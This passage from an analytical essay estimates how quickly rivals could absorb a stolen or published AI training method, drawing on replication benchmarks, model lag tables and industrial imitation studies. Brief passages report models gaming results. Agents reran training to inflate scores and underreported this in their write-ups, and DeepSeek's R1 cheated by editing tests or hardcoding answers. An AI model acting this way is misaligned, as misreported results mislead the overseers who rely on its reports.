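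The best-documented reproduction of a large language model is Meta's OPT-175B, which was modeled on GPT-3. In its May 2020 paper, OpenAI gave GPT-3's dimensions, batch size, learning rate and mixture of data, but not the code or the dataset. Meta released its model two years later, along with the engineers' logbook. The logbook describes how they kept the training run going, which OpenAI's paper had left out. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines. When the loss diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model and lowered the learning rate. The finished model performed about as well as GPT-3 on average.

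Missing skill added less than a month to Meta's main training run, though it may have delayed the team more during preparation. The run took about two months on 992 chips. At the speed those chips reached, it would have taken about one month without interruptions, so breakdowns and restarts roughly doubled the time. Some of the extra month came from hardware failures that would have delayed an experienced team too. Two years would be a poor estimate of the absorption delay, because Meta's logbook begins only in the autumn of 2021.

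The loss functions, training code and data these teams lacked were mostly in files at the original lab. The same was probably true when ByteDance's team spent up to eight weeks repairing DeepSeek's published algorithm, and when several labs followed OpenAI's o1 within months. A thief would have the files but may lack the experience to decide whether to lower the learning rate or wait when a training run goes badly on a new cluster. AI agents might now supply some of that experience.

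### Early tests of agents on replication

An *agent* is a model that plans, runs code and acts on the results by itself. In 2025 two benchmarks tested whether agents could do a small version of what the OpenFold and OPT teams did.

In the first, OpenAI's PaperBench, agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference, writing the code from scratch. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which broke the work into 8,316 small items. A language model did the marking, because a single attempt can take an expert tens of hours to mark. The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had machine learning doctorates or were studying for them scored 41% in 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. The model was ahead for the first day but then stopped improving, while the people continued to improve.

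Even the human participants in PaperBench got less than halfway in two days of work. Papers leave out a lot, and PaperBench's rules forbade looking at the original code, so its scores are probably better evidence of how well people or agents can rebuild work from a description than of how well they could use a stolen repository.

The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, from researchers at Meta, comes closer to the theft case. It uses a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips, where each record-holder publishes their code. An agent receives the code behind one record and has to match the next. It may also get hints, ranging from pseudocode to a short paper describing the change. Across 19 records, agents recovered less than a fifth of the speed-up from one record to the next without hints, and less than half with the best hints.

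The models in those tests are now very old. *InnovatorBench*, by Wu and colleagues, found that agents running somewhat newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, still had trouble with open-ended research tasks. The agents were impatient, managed their computing resources badly, and struggled most on tasks with fragile algorithms. Impatience is a serious fault in anyone overseeing a training run, because a run that looks bad often recovers.

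Later models do better on similar tasks. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest like the one above, but for training a small image classifier. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. Claude Fable added new ideas to the best existing method. The tester ran each solution 200 times to separate real gains from luck, a sensible check because models may engage in specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while missing its point).

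*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) is the nearest successor to PaperBench. It has 310 tasks drawn from 100 published papers. In each task, an agent must redraw one figure from a paper by running the experiments, and only the judge sees the original. Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, directs a model with an estimated 5 trillion, and the pair do meaningfully better than the larger model alone. So at least part of the skill of replication seems to be separate from general ability, and small enough that a rival could train it cheaply.

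In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that evaluates what AI models can do, write that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Agents inside OpenAI

Benchmarks use tidy tasks, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents succeed, without human help, on real tasks that its researchers give them. The estimated success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The estimates cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

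Both numbers matter for the absorption delay. Watching a run for trouble is one of the main skills that a repository lacks, but OpenAI's 79% estimate may overstate how much agents would help a thief do it. Most checks on a healthy run have an easy answer, so an agent can score well while missing the rare fault that ruins a model. The random-seed bug in Hugging Face's SmolLM3, for example, left the loss curve looking fine for two days. OpenAI's estimate also covers agents working beside people who know what the company's runs normally look like and can tell the agent what to watch for.

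The 25% is a problem for any rival with different chips. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating its own attempts, which takes the same kind of code as serving users. A rival that stole the leader's code would have to adapt it from the leader's hardware to its own, and OpenAI's agents usually failed at this sort of work without help.

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but they are improving. On work that would take a person two to four hours, their unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On work that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could come from people learning which tasks to hand over. A rival's engineers would have to learn this too, but they could practise on their own work before stealing anything.

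OpenAI's researchers still complain about the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In interviews, they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Inventing a method and following one

Inventing a training method is harder than applying one, and Epoch AI has tested agents on both. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation built around a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, were each told to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet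 access.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method slowed training. Comparing scores after similar training times and counting only the part of the method that the rules allowed reduces this to 15%. Even that part seems to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention them. Catching this takes experience, so a rival that relies on agents because its own people lack experience is badly placed to do it.

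Epoch AI's follow-up tests are more relevant to theft, because a thief doesn't need to invent the method. By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out that appeared to have memorised the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the paper's score. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text, and it did not match the original score either. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

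Like Collins's laser builders, Fable 5.1 had only written instructions, and it failed in a similar way. The method had worked for its inventors, so the bad results probably came from a wrong setting or from stopping too early, and somebody who had seen it work would have kept going.

Still, this is one paper, and the agents worked alone. They had a description of the method (or a memory of one), whereas a thief would have the code with the right settings, as well as good engineers. I expect the same agents would do much better with the SDPO repository and a person telling them to keep trying, but Epoch AI has not reported that test.

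### What an agent can't learn by reading

An agent can have access to a whole repository without understanding it. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on specialised software projects, where it had to write a missing function and pass the project's tests. The agent ran on DeepSeek's V3.2 and solved 19.1% of the tasks on its first attempt. Giving it all the existing code that the correct answer depended on raised this to roughly 23%. When the agent also explored the repository and wrote itself a summary, its score barely changed.

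In one task, the agent had to set up a document search system. The project wrapped every search query in a standard template before encoding it, so the documents needed the same template for queries and documents to match correctly. This requirement wasn't in any file. The agent left the template out, and its code ran without an error but failed every test. It never looked for the missing rule because it had seen no sign that one existed.

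This is a mild case of what Jiang and colleagues call tacit knowledge, because someone who read both halves of the program together could have worked out the rule. It is closer to Collins's electrodes, where one sentence would have been enough to convey the knowledge, than to a skill that nobody could put into words.

Their remedy is to delete a working function, have the agent rewrite it, and run both versions on the same inputs. Where the outputs differ, the agent has misunderstood something, so it revises its code and records what it learned for later tasks. Agents that had practised this way solved 16.7% more tasks than agents using the best competing method. The remedy would suit a thief well, because a stolen repository is full of working functions to practise on.

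Training runs are harder to practise on than code, because a wrong setting may show up only after days on thousands of chips. The leader's run logs would give the rival a reference to check its own run against. If the log gives a loss of 2.31 after 100 billion tokens and the rival's run is at 2.38, the rival knows that something is wrong, even if nobody on its staff could have told without the log. For a rival with good agents, the logs may be worth nearly as much as the code.

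### Whether agents help the rival or the leader

Agents could shorten the absorption delay for everyone, or they could mainly help the leader, which has the best ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some evidence of how much a better agent helps. Its pilot randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months apart, and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The group using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour Opus 4.6 result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

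Suppose that absorbing a recipe takes three months with the newest agents, and that the rival's agents are four months behind. If all the work slowed down by a factor of 1.8, the rival would do 2.2 months' worth of work in its first four months. It would then have today's newest agents and finish the rest in about three weeks, for a total of 4.8 months. But agents can't speed up a training run. If half of the three months was spent waiting for chips to finish runs, the total would be about 4.1 months, so the worse agents would have added only about one month. The 1.8 comes from a single small task and could easily be different for debugging a large cluster.

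The lag may be longer than four months. A foreign thief could hardly paste stolen code into the victim's own AI service, so it would probably run open-weight models on its own chips. The best of these match the hacking ability of closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The leader can also use its own models before releasing them, as The Rundown AI points out.

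Cost is less of an obstacle. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices. Giving 100 engineers the same amount for six months would cost a rival about $30 million, or 15% of the cost of a $200 million pretraining run. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken at face value, this means 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. A rival would get most of that benefit from slightly older agents.

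The leader's advantage is clearer in how fast it progresses. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wider interval of about 1.3 to 3 for capabilities in general.

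Faster growth in a leader's effective compute doesn't lengthen the absorption delay, but it puts the rival further behind for each month of delay. At the usual rate of fifteenfold a year, the leader's effective compute doubles in three months. If growth were 1.9 times as fast, it would rise 3.6-fold in the same three months. Epoch AI thought in April that the gains from running more of the best AIs on a lab's own research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

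Agents may also change where a lab keeps its know-how. If a lab trains its agents on its own experiments, some of its engineers' knowledge ends up in the agents' weights, and a thief who took only code and recipes would miss it. But agents also leave transcripts. In Epoch AI's test, both models' transcripts indicated that their reruns would inflate the scores, but neither write-up mentioned this. A lab that keeps such transcripts has a record of why it abandoned a run or distrusted a result, which human engineers seldom write down. Anyone who steals the transcripts gets those reasons too.

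For a well-funded rival, the help from its own agents probably outweighs the month or two it loses by having worse ones. This help is no reason to cut the nine-month limit drawn from Amazon's catch-up, because the limit presumably already includes whatever time agents saved. Amazon's engineers did that work between December 2025 and December 2026, when capable coding agents were already on sale.

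## Whether each new training method restarts the delay

Amazon's nine months is a limit for a rival catching up with methods that much of the field already used. If the leader changes its method, an experienced rival might become a beginner again. Under the *steady-erosion hypothesis*, such a change hardly matters, because open tools, published papers and engineers who change jobs keep making the skill easier to acquire, and rivals match each generation of models faster than the one before. Under the *reset hypothesis*, each new training method requires experience that only the leading lab has at first, so the lag jumps when the method arrives and then falls as rivals practise.

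Both hypotheses predict that lags shrink within a paradigm, and they disagree only about what happens when the paradigm changes. Since labs began pretraining large language models at scale, the paradigm has changed twice, to reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024 and to reinforcement learning on long agent tasks during 2025 and 2026.

### Pretraining at scale

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, listed five cases of AI capabilities spreading beyond their original developer. They wrote that others commonly reproduce or improve on a new result within one to two years, but warned that their cases might not be typical.

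| Original | Follower | Time | What the follower had |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of faces | Anyone | Immediate | Code that Nvidia had released |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Anyone | 1 week | Leaked weights |
| ChatGPT | Stanford's Alpaca | 3 months | LLaMA's weights and answers from an OpenAI model |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months | OpenAI's paper |
| AlphaFold 2 | OpenFold | 2 years | DeepMind's paper, after the first eight months |

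The times depend mostly on how much the follower was given. Only Gopher and OpenFold involved training a comparable model from scratch, and Gopher's seven months is a low figure because it ends when DeepMind had the model, a year before DeepMind announced it.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but were held back because they didn't know how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. They learned both from OpenAI's papers. Rethink Priorities estimates that without those papers, anyone else would have taken another six months to make the discovery, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. Meta's deliberate copy, OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3, but much of that time passed before Meta's team started.

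Rivals took longer to match GPT-4 than DeepMind had taken to match GPT-3, although the paradigm was the same. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Anthropic first matched GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, a year after GPT-4's release, and a Chinese lab did so after 14 months. GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, and OpenAI had stopped publishing its methods. So a jump in scale or secrecy can lengthen the lag without a new paradigm, which makes it harder to attribute a later increase in the lag to a change of method.

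By the end of 2024, rivals were catching up much faster. METR measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, managed 18-minute tasks. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with almost no reinforcement learning, matched that six months later.

### Two clocks for o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months later. On METR's tests, R1 completed 27-minute tasks, compared with 22-minute tasks for o1-preview.

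OpenAI had known about the method for much longer. Shlegeris points out that the project, then called "Q*", existed by November 2023 at the latest. R1 came about 14 months after that.

The table lists o1 alongside three earlier cases. For GPT-3, the inside date is when Rethink Priorities estimates OpenAI could have published the paper. For GPT-4, it is when OpenAI finished pretraining the model, about seven months before release. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the inside figure comes from Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei knew when Anthropic had trained the model, and he judged DeepSeek-V3 close to American models seven to ten months older.

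| Leader's model | Rival's model | Months from public release | Months from inside date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 | 27 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | First Chinese model to match it, May 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | 14 |

On the public clock, the lag falls at every step, including the step to a new paradigm, as the steady-erosion hypothesis predicts. For the same four pairs of models, the lag on the inside clock falls to under a year while pretraining is a mature method, then rises to 14 months when reasoning arrives, as the reset hypothesis predicts.

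Measuring the lag from internal milestones probably exaggerates the jump for o1. The o1 measurement starts from an early research result, whereas the others start from a trained model or a paper that was ready to publish. OpenAI hasn't said when it finished training o1. If it finished three months before the preview, the comparable lag would be about seven months, and there would be no jump.

Neither clock measures the absorption delay. In November 2023, rivals had no recipe and may not have known that one existed. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. No other lab released a comparable model in the ten months before the preview, which suggests that rediscovery would have taken longer than the six months estimated for GPT-3.

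From September 2024, rivals knew that the method worked and roughly what it achieved, but they had no code. If DeepSeek began only then, it would have needed at most four months with OpenAI's code. But DeepSeek may have begun earlier. Alibaba released a preview of its own reasoning model, QwQ, on 28 November, only 11 weeks after o1-preview, which is very fast if it was starting from scratch.

The delay before R1 may also have been mostly the time DeepSeek needed to build V3, the pretrained model underneath it, which it released only 25 days before R1. Amodei thought that producing R1 was probably very cheap once V3 existed. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ in total for R1, so the reasoning stage added about 18%. If a spy had brought DeepSeek the o1 method in November 2023, the company would have had to apply it to a much weaker model, because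 its best model then had 67 billion parameters and had been trained with about a quarter of V3's computation.

### Long agent tasks

No single launch marks the start of reinforcement learning on long agent tasks the way o1 marks the start of reasoning, so the lags from 2024 onwards have to be read as a series, with an uncertain boundary between the two methods somewhere in 2025. The next table uses Epoch AI's own rule for comparing the two countries, which counts a Chinese model as matching an American one when it comes within a point of it on Epoch AI's index. K3's score is scaling01's estimate.

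| American model | Chinese model | Months to match |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
| o1, December 2024 | Updated R1, May 2025 | 6 |
| o3, April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 7½ |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, March 2026 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 |

The lag doubled between o1-preview and GPT-5, then fell. Tests of agent skills give limited support for this pattern. In mid-2025, METR found DeepSeek's models about level with American models from late 2024. The updated R1 managed tasks of 31 minutes, compared with 29 minutes for a Claude model seven months older and 39 for o1. The error margins are very wide (13 to 64 minutes for the updated R1), and METR worked for only about a day to get the best out of each model. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight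 models six to ten months behind frontier closed models for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in 2026.

By then Chinese labs were building models specifically for agent work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as designed for coding and long agent jobs. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, and narrowly beat the leading American models on some agent benchmarks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released less than two months earlier, scored 44. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, so these results may overstate the Chinese models' abilities.

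The rise and fall fits the reset hypothesis if agent training arrived in mid-2025. Rivals would have lost ground while they learned to do it, then regained that ground. But it also fits an argument Amodei made in January 2025, before most of these models existed. He said reasoning was at a "crossover point" where labs were still spending so little on the new stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could make a good reasoning model if they had a strong pretrained one. He expected this to end quickly as labs raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

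On Amodei's account, a new paradigm narrows the gap at first and widens it later, the opposite of what a restarted delay would look like. The months from o1-preview to GPT-5 could be the late part of the reasoning paradigm, when money and chips began to matter, or the early part of the agent paradigm, when experience did. Both readings use the same lags and differ only in where they divide the two paradigms. Amodei was arguing for export controls on chips and runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, so he had reasons to expect that scale would win. His argument doesn't explain why the lag fell again in 2026, when the leaders were spending more than ever.

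Release dates also account for some of the movement. Kimi K3 drew level with Claude Opus 4.6 after five months, but it also passed GPT-5.2, which was seven months old. A rival that releases a big improvement twice a year will appear to catch up suddenly and then slip back. The scores also change between versions of Epoch AI's list. In an older version, V3.2 was two points below o3, not within one. If V3.2 doesn't count as a match, o3's lag lasts more than nine months, until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026.

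A still newer paradigm would provide another test, but none has a clear public starting date. On-policy distillation became important only recently, but it is a published technique that DeepSeek already uses, so it isn't a secret that could keep rivals behind. The public record is also unlikely to reveal a secret method. Someone checking it in the summer of 2024 would have found no new paradigm, even though OpenAI had known about the reasoning method for more than half a year.

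### What forecasters expected

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecast that secrecy would widen the gap between the leading labs and everyone else, which goes further than temporarily restarting the delay. He named reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data as candidates for the next paradigm, which he thought could matter as much as the original language model had. He also expected the crucial secrets to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

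Amodei says every leading lab regularly finds improvements worth about 1.2 times the computation, sometimes finds one worth double, and very occasionally finds one worth ten times. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, missing a 1.2-fold improvement sets a rival back less than a month, and missing a tenfold one sets it back ten months. A secret paradigm that gives a tenfold improvement should therefore be easy to see in rivals' lags while it stays secret.

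Reinforcement learning for reasoning became public a few months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and a Chinese lab had it four months later. Aschenbrenner could reply that the secrets leaked, as he had warned. The lags can't rule that out, because a leaked method and a rediscovered one produce the same result on a benchmark. But releasing o1 in itself showed rivals that the approach worked and was worth their best people's time, and no security measure could have prevented this once OpenAI had a product to sell.

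Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that closed-source moats are temporary when a technology is changing quickly, and that secrecy wouldn't stop others from catching up with OpenAI. R1 supports this. But Liang also said that DeepSeek's own moat was its team and the know-how they were accumulating. A company can publish its methods, as DeepSeek does, and still expect to keep an advantage if the people who developed them are better at using them than anyone who reads the paper.

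Epoch AI's data don't clearly favour either side. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put open-weight models from any country three months and seven points on the index behind the leaders. For the first five months of 2026, the gap was four months and eight points, or six months if an open model has to score strictly higher to count as having caught up. The gap should have grown by more than that if secret training methods were pulling the leaders away, and it should have shrunk if the barriers were steadily eroding.

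Epoch AI's weak guess in *Keeping up with the GPTs* is that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the gap in computing power has. If that is right, experience has little effect on the lag, and both hypotheses concern only fluctuations around a level that computing power determines.

There are too few cases to tell whether each new training method restarts the delay. With only two changes of paradigm, a lag that was equally likely to rise or fall each time would fall both times with a probability of one in four. The followers in the later cases are also the same few Chinese companies, which read each other's papers and face the same export controls. One good decision at DeepSeek or Moonshot can change the recorded lags by several months.

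### Which experience carries over

Although there are few cases to judge from, a good deal of pretraining experience still applies when a lab changes training methods. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so a lab needs a good one to do this stage well. Clusters also fail in many of the same ways under both methods, so engineers who have learned to find a slow data loader or a faulty chip can still use that skill.

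For the first of these paradigms, Rethink Priorities estimated that a team spending about $10 million on computing could have copied GPT-3 with four people who had a combined two years' experience of training models with at least a billion parameters. With $2 million, the team would have had to get nearly everything right the first time, which only the top three to seven labs could have done. A well-funded rival can therefore make up for some missing skill by spending more on computing.

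According to the same study, open-source software for large-scale training sped up the followers, but publicity about GPT-3 and donated computing power mattered more. Copying GPT-3 did become cheaper. The final training run cost OpenAI an estimated $12 million and Meta $1.7 million, a sevenfold fall in two years. Newer chips were up to six times as efficient, though, so better hardware could account for most of the saving. This is fairly weak evidence that shared tools were lowering the barrier.

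Reinforcement learning also requires engineers to build things that a pretraining team has never had to make: thousands of practice tasks, software environments for the model to work in, and graders that decide whether it succeeded. Graders are easy to get wrong. METR caught the updated R1 trying to cheat 15 times in 1,048 test runs. Models that cheated mostly wrote in the expected answers or edited the tests. METR's staff spotted this by reading transcripts, but during training, a grader that missed the cheating would reward it. ByteDance's trouble with DeepSeek's algorithm also came partly from badly designed rewards, and years of watching pretraining losses would not have prepared anyone for that problem.

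Meta is the best example of a lab that seems to have been set back by a change of method. Nine months after Meta had been close to the frontier, its Llama 4 Maverick scored below o1-preview, a model then almost seven months old, on Epoch AI's index. A shortage of chips can't be the reason, because DeepSeek had far fewer chips and went through the same change without a setback. The change evidently didn't force every experienced lab to start again, and Meta's managers may have decided too late that reasoning mattered.

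A rival that stole the leader's files would be in a better position than Meta was, because tasks, environments and graders are code or data, so the files would contain most of what an experienced pretraining team lacks. The rival would also know from the start that the method works. It would still have to learn by practice to tell whether a rising reward means that the model is improving or that it has found a weakness in the grader. The leader's engineers may have written little of this down while the method was new.

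A young method may nevertheless be easier to absorb than a mature one. A rival can get a $1 million training stage wrong five times in a month and learn something each time. Once that stage costs hundreds of millions and runs for weeks, the rival learns more slowly from its mistakes, and the scale is new to it even if the method isn't. The files from a mature method would contain more fixes and better logs, which would offset some of this. R1 was an easy case because DeepSeek followed o1 while the training was still small. Its four months therefore can't be used as a limit for a rival that steals a recipe after the leader has scaled it up. Amazon's nine months is the better guide, because agent training was already expensive by then.

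## Imitation and technology transfer times in other industries

The limits on the delay so far come from a handful of AI companies, none of which is known to have had the leader's code. Other industries have a longer record of copying. Economists have measured how long manufacturers take to imitate each other's products and what it costs to teach a factory's methods to others. These figures can serve as a *base rate*, the usual result in similar cases, which is a starting point for an estimate before considering the details.

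### How long companies take to copy a product

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first systematic measurement of imitation times in 1981. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what copying would take. The researchers measured the imitator's time from the start of applied research on its version to the date that version went on sale, and measured the innovator's time the same way.

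On average, imitation took about 70% as long as the original innovation and cost about 65% as much. The ratio of imitation time to innovation time varied widely, and was between 0.40 and 1.00 for about half of the products. If the rest were split evenly above and below that range, a quarter of the products took longer to copy than to invent.

For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, although the copy was no better. Often the innovator's patents did not disclose know-how it had gained from making related products. Some of this know-how was presumably tacit skill, but Mansfield's definition also covers technical information that may have been in the company's files, where a thief could have found it. Much of the variation in cost had nothing to do with skill. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, attributes it to the share of the innovator's budget spent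 on research, to drug regulation, and to whether another firm held a patent on the material.

Managers supplied these numbers, and their memories and guesses may be wrong. A larger survey by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) allows a partial check. Its respondents thought patents raised the cost of copying electronics by 7 to 15%, compared with about 7% in the earlier study. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but this comparison doesn't test the time ratio.

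Before copying a product, a rival has to learn about it. Mansfield (1985) asked 100 American firms how quickly rivals did so. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Aschenbrenner's forecast that crucial AI secrets would leak to China within 12 to 24 months is therefore fairly ordinary for industry.

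Using leaked knowledge can take much longer than acquiring it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* tracked citations between companies and found that the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A company may understand a rival's method for years before building anything on it, perhaps because it has no use for the method yet.

### Teaching a willing partner

*Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) valued the resources that companies needed to get a manufacturing technology working in another country. The costs were considerable across 26 projects, according to *Towards a revised framework*, a review on the United Nations University's website. They were higher for complex technologies and for recipients far behind the supplier, and they fell after the first transfer. Teece was testing economists' former assumption that passing on an existing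 technology cost almost nothing, since using knowledge doesn't use it up.

A rival that steals several recipes from the same lab should also get faster, because after the first it knows how the lab organises its code and logs. But some of the saving in Teece's projects probably came from suppliers learning how to teach, which wouldn't help a thief.

Companies can transfer technology faster by spending more. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece, 1977) used 20 international projects to estimate how much more a transfer costs when companies hurry. It expressed this as an elasticity, the percentage rise in cost for each 1% cut in time. With an elasticity of 1.5, for example, finishing a six-month transfer in five months (a cut of about 17%) would cost 25% more. The elasticities were higher for technologies that nobody had yet commercialised. So a rich AI rival could shorten its delay by running more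 experiments at once, but this would cost most when the leader's method was new.

Some recipients failed to learn a technology even with a teacher. *Towards a revised framework* describes a study by Bell and Scott-Kemmis of British companies that supplied technology to Indian ones. In 40% of cases, the supplier believed the recipient had not absorbed the know-how. One recipient admitted that "we under estimated how much specialized knowledge was needed". Other recipients had cut their training budgets, and Indian limits on payments gave suppliers little reason to make an effort. A rival willing to steal a training recipe would presumably try harder to learn than these recipients did.

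Several of the Indian companies received little more than drawings and specifications, so they were roughly in the position of a rival with a stolen repository. These documents were sometimes enough to start production and make a profit, but the companies didn't learn from them how to improve the product. Similarly, a good repository could be enough for an AI rival to reach the leader's level at the time of the theft, but the rival would need more than that to train the next model.

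*Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* (Zander and Kogut, 1995) examined how quickly companies moved the manufacture of new products across borders. It found that how far a company had codified a capability, and how easily it could teach it, significantly affected the speed of the transfer. These were transfers that the owner wanted. It is less clear whether codified knowledge also leaks faster, though evidence from two products in the 1981 study suggests that it does. Their makers had kept the essential information secret, and thought a patent would have made copying quicker and cheaper by disclosing it.

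According to Zander and Kogut, codifying knowledge has competitive value, so companies under pressure to move fast have a reason to do it. A lab that is hiring quickly or handing work to AI agents will want to write down its methods for the same reason, and a thief would then find more of those methods in its files.

### Whether modern weapons are too complex to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that countries imitating advanced weapons have lost most of their old advantage. This contradicts the usual assumption among international relations scholars that a country can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. The Gillis argue that weapons have become exponentially more complex, which changed how countries have to produce them. This made the weapons' performance harder to match, by enough to cancel the help that imitators get from globalisation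 and better communications.

Gilli and Gilli contrast Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, with China, which has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite modern espionage. According to a summary of their article, imitation "no longer saves time or money", which would put both of Mansfield's ratios, for time and for cost, at one or above.

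Fighter jets are hard to copy partly because small flaws matter. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with one engine, and China lagged in jet engines and aerospace software as well as stealth. The Gillis also think much of the necessary know-how is tacit. In War on the Rocks, they quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

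*Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019), published in The Diplomat, points out that if the Gillis are right, the advantage of moving first in military technology may be growing. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' article in *Correspondence* (2019), and the Gillis answered them. A separate report from the think tank CNAS (2019) took a different view of China's prospects, noting that the Soviet Union never matched American military technology but warning that China might.

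Two rivalries are thin evidence for a trend lasting more than a century. Teece's results suggest another explanation for the contrast between them, because transfers cost more when the recipient is far behind. Germany was already a leading industrial power when it copied the Dreadnought, while China started its stealth programme far behind the United States. That difference could have produced the contrast even if weapons had not become more complex. The Gillis also ask whether an imitator can match the best weapons, but a slightly worse fighter may still be good enough to worry an opponent.

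Failures do less damage in AI training than in jet engines. Meta finished training its copy of GPT-3 despite dozens of restarts, whereas a single engine failure can destroy the aircraft. Stolen training code also automates part of the work, while someone who steals an engine drawing still needs the machines that make the blades. But large clusters have many parts that can fail together, and China's trouble with aerospace software suggests that software isn't always easy to copy.

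### Applying the base rate to a ten-month training method

OpenAI had its reasoning method at least ten months before it released o1-preview. If imitation takes 70% as long as innovation, a rival would need

10 months × 0.70 = 7 months.

Using ratios of 0.40 and 1.00 instead gives a range of four to ten months, which should cover about half of all cases if AI resembles Mansfield's industries. The ratio is about 0.4 for DeepSeek's R1, at the fast end of this range, and about 0.25 for Alibaba's QwQ. The true ratios would be higher if those companies started before OpenAI's release, and lower if OpenAI worked on the method for more than ten months.

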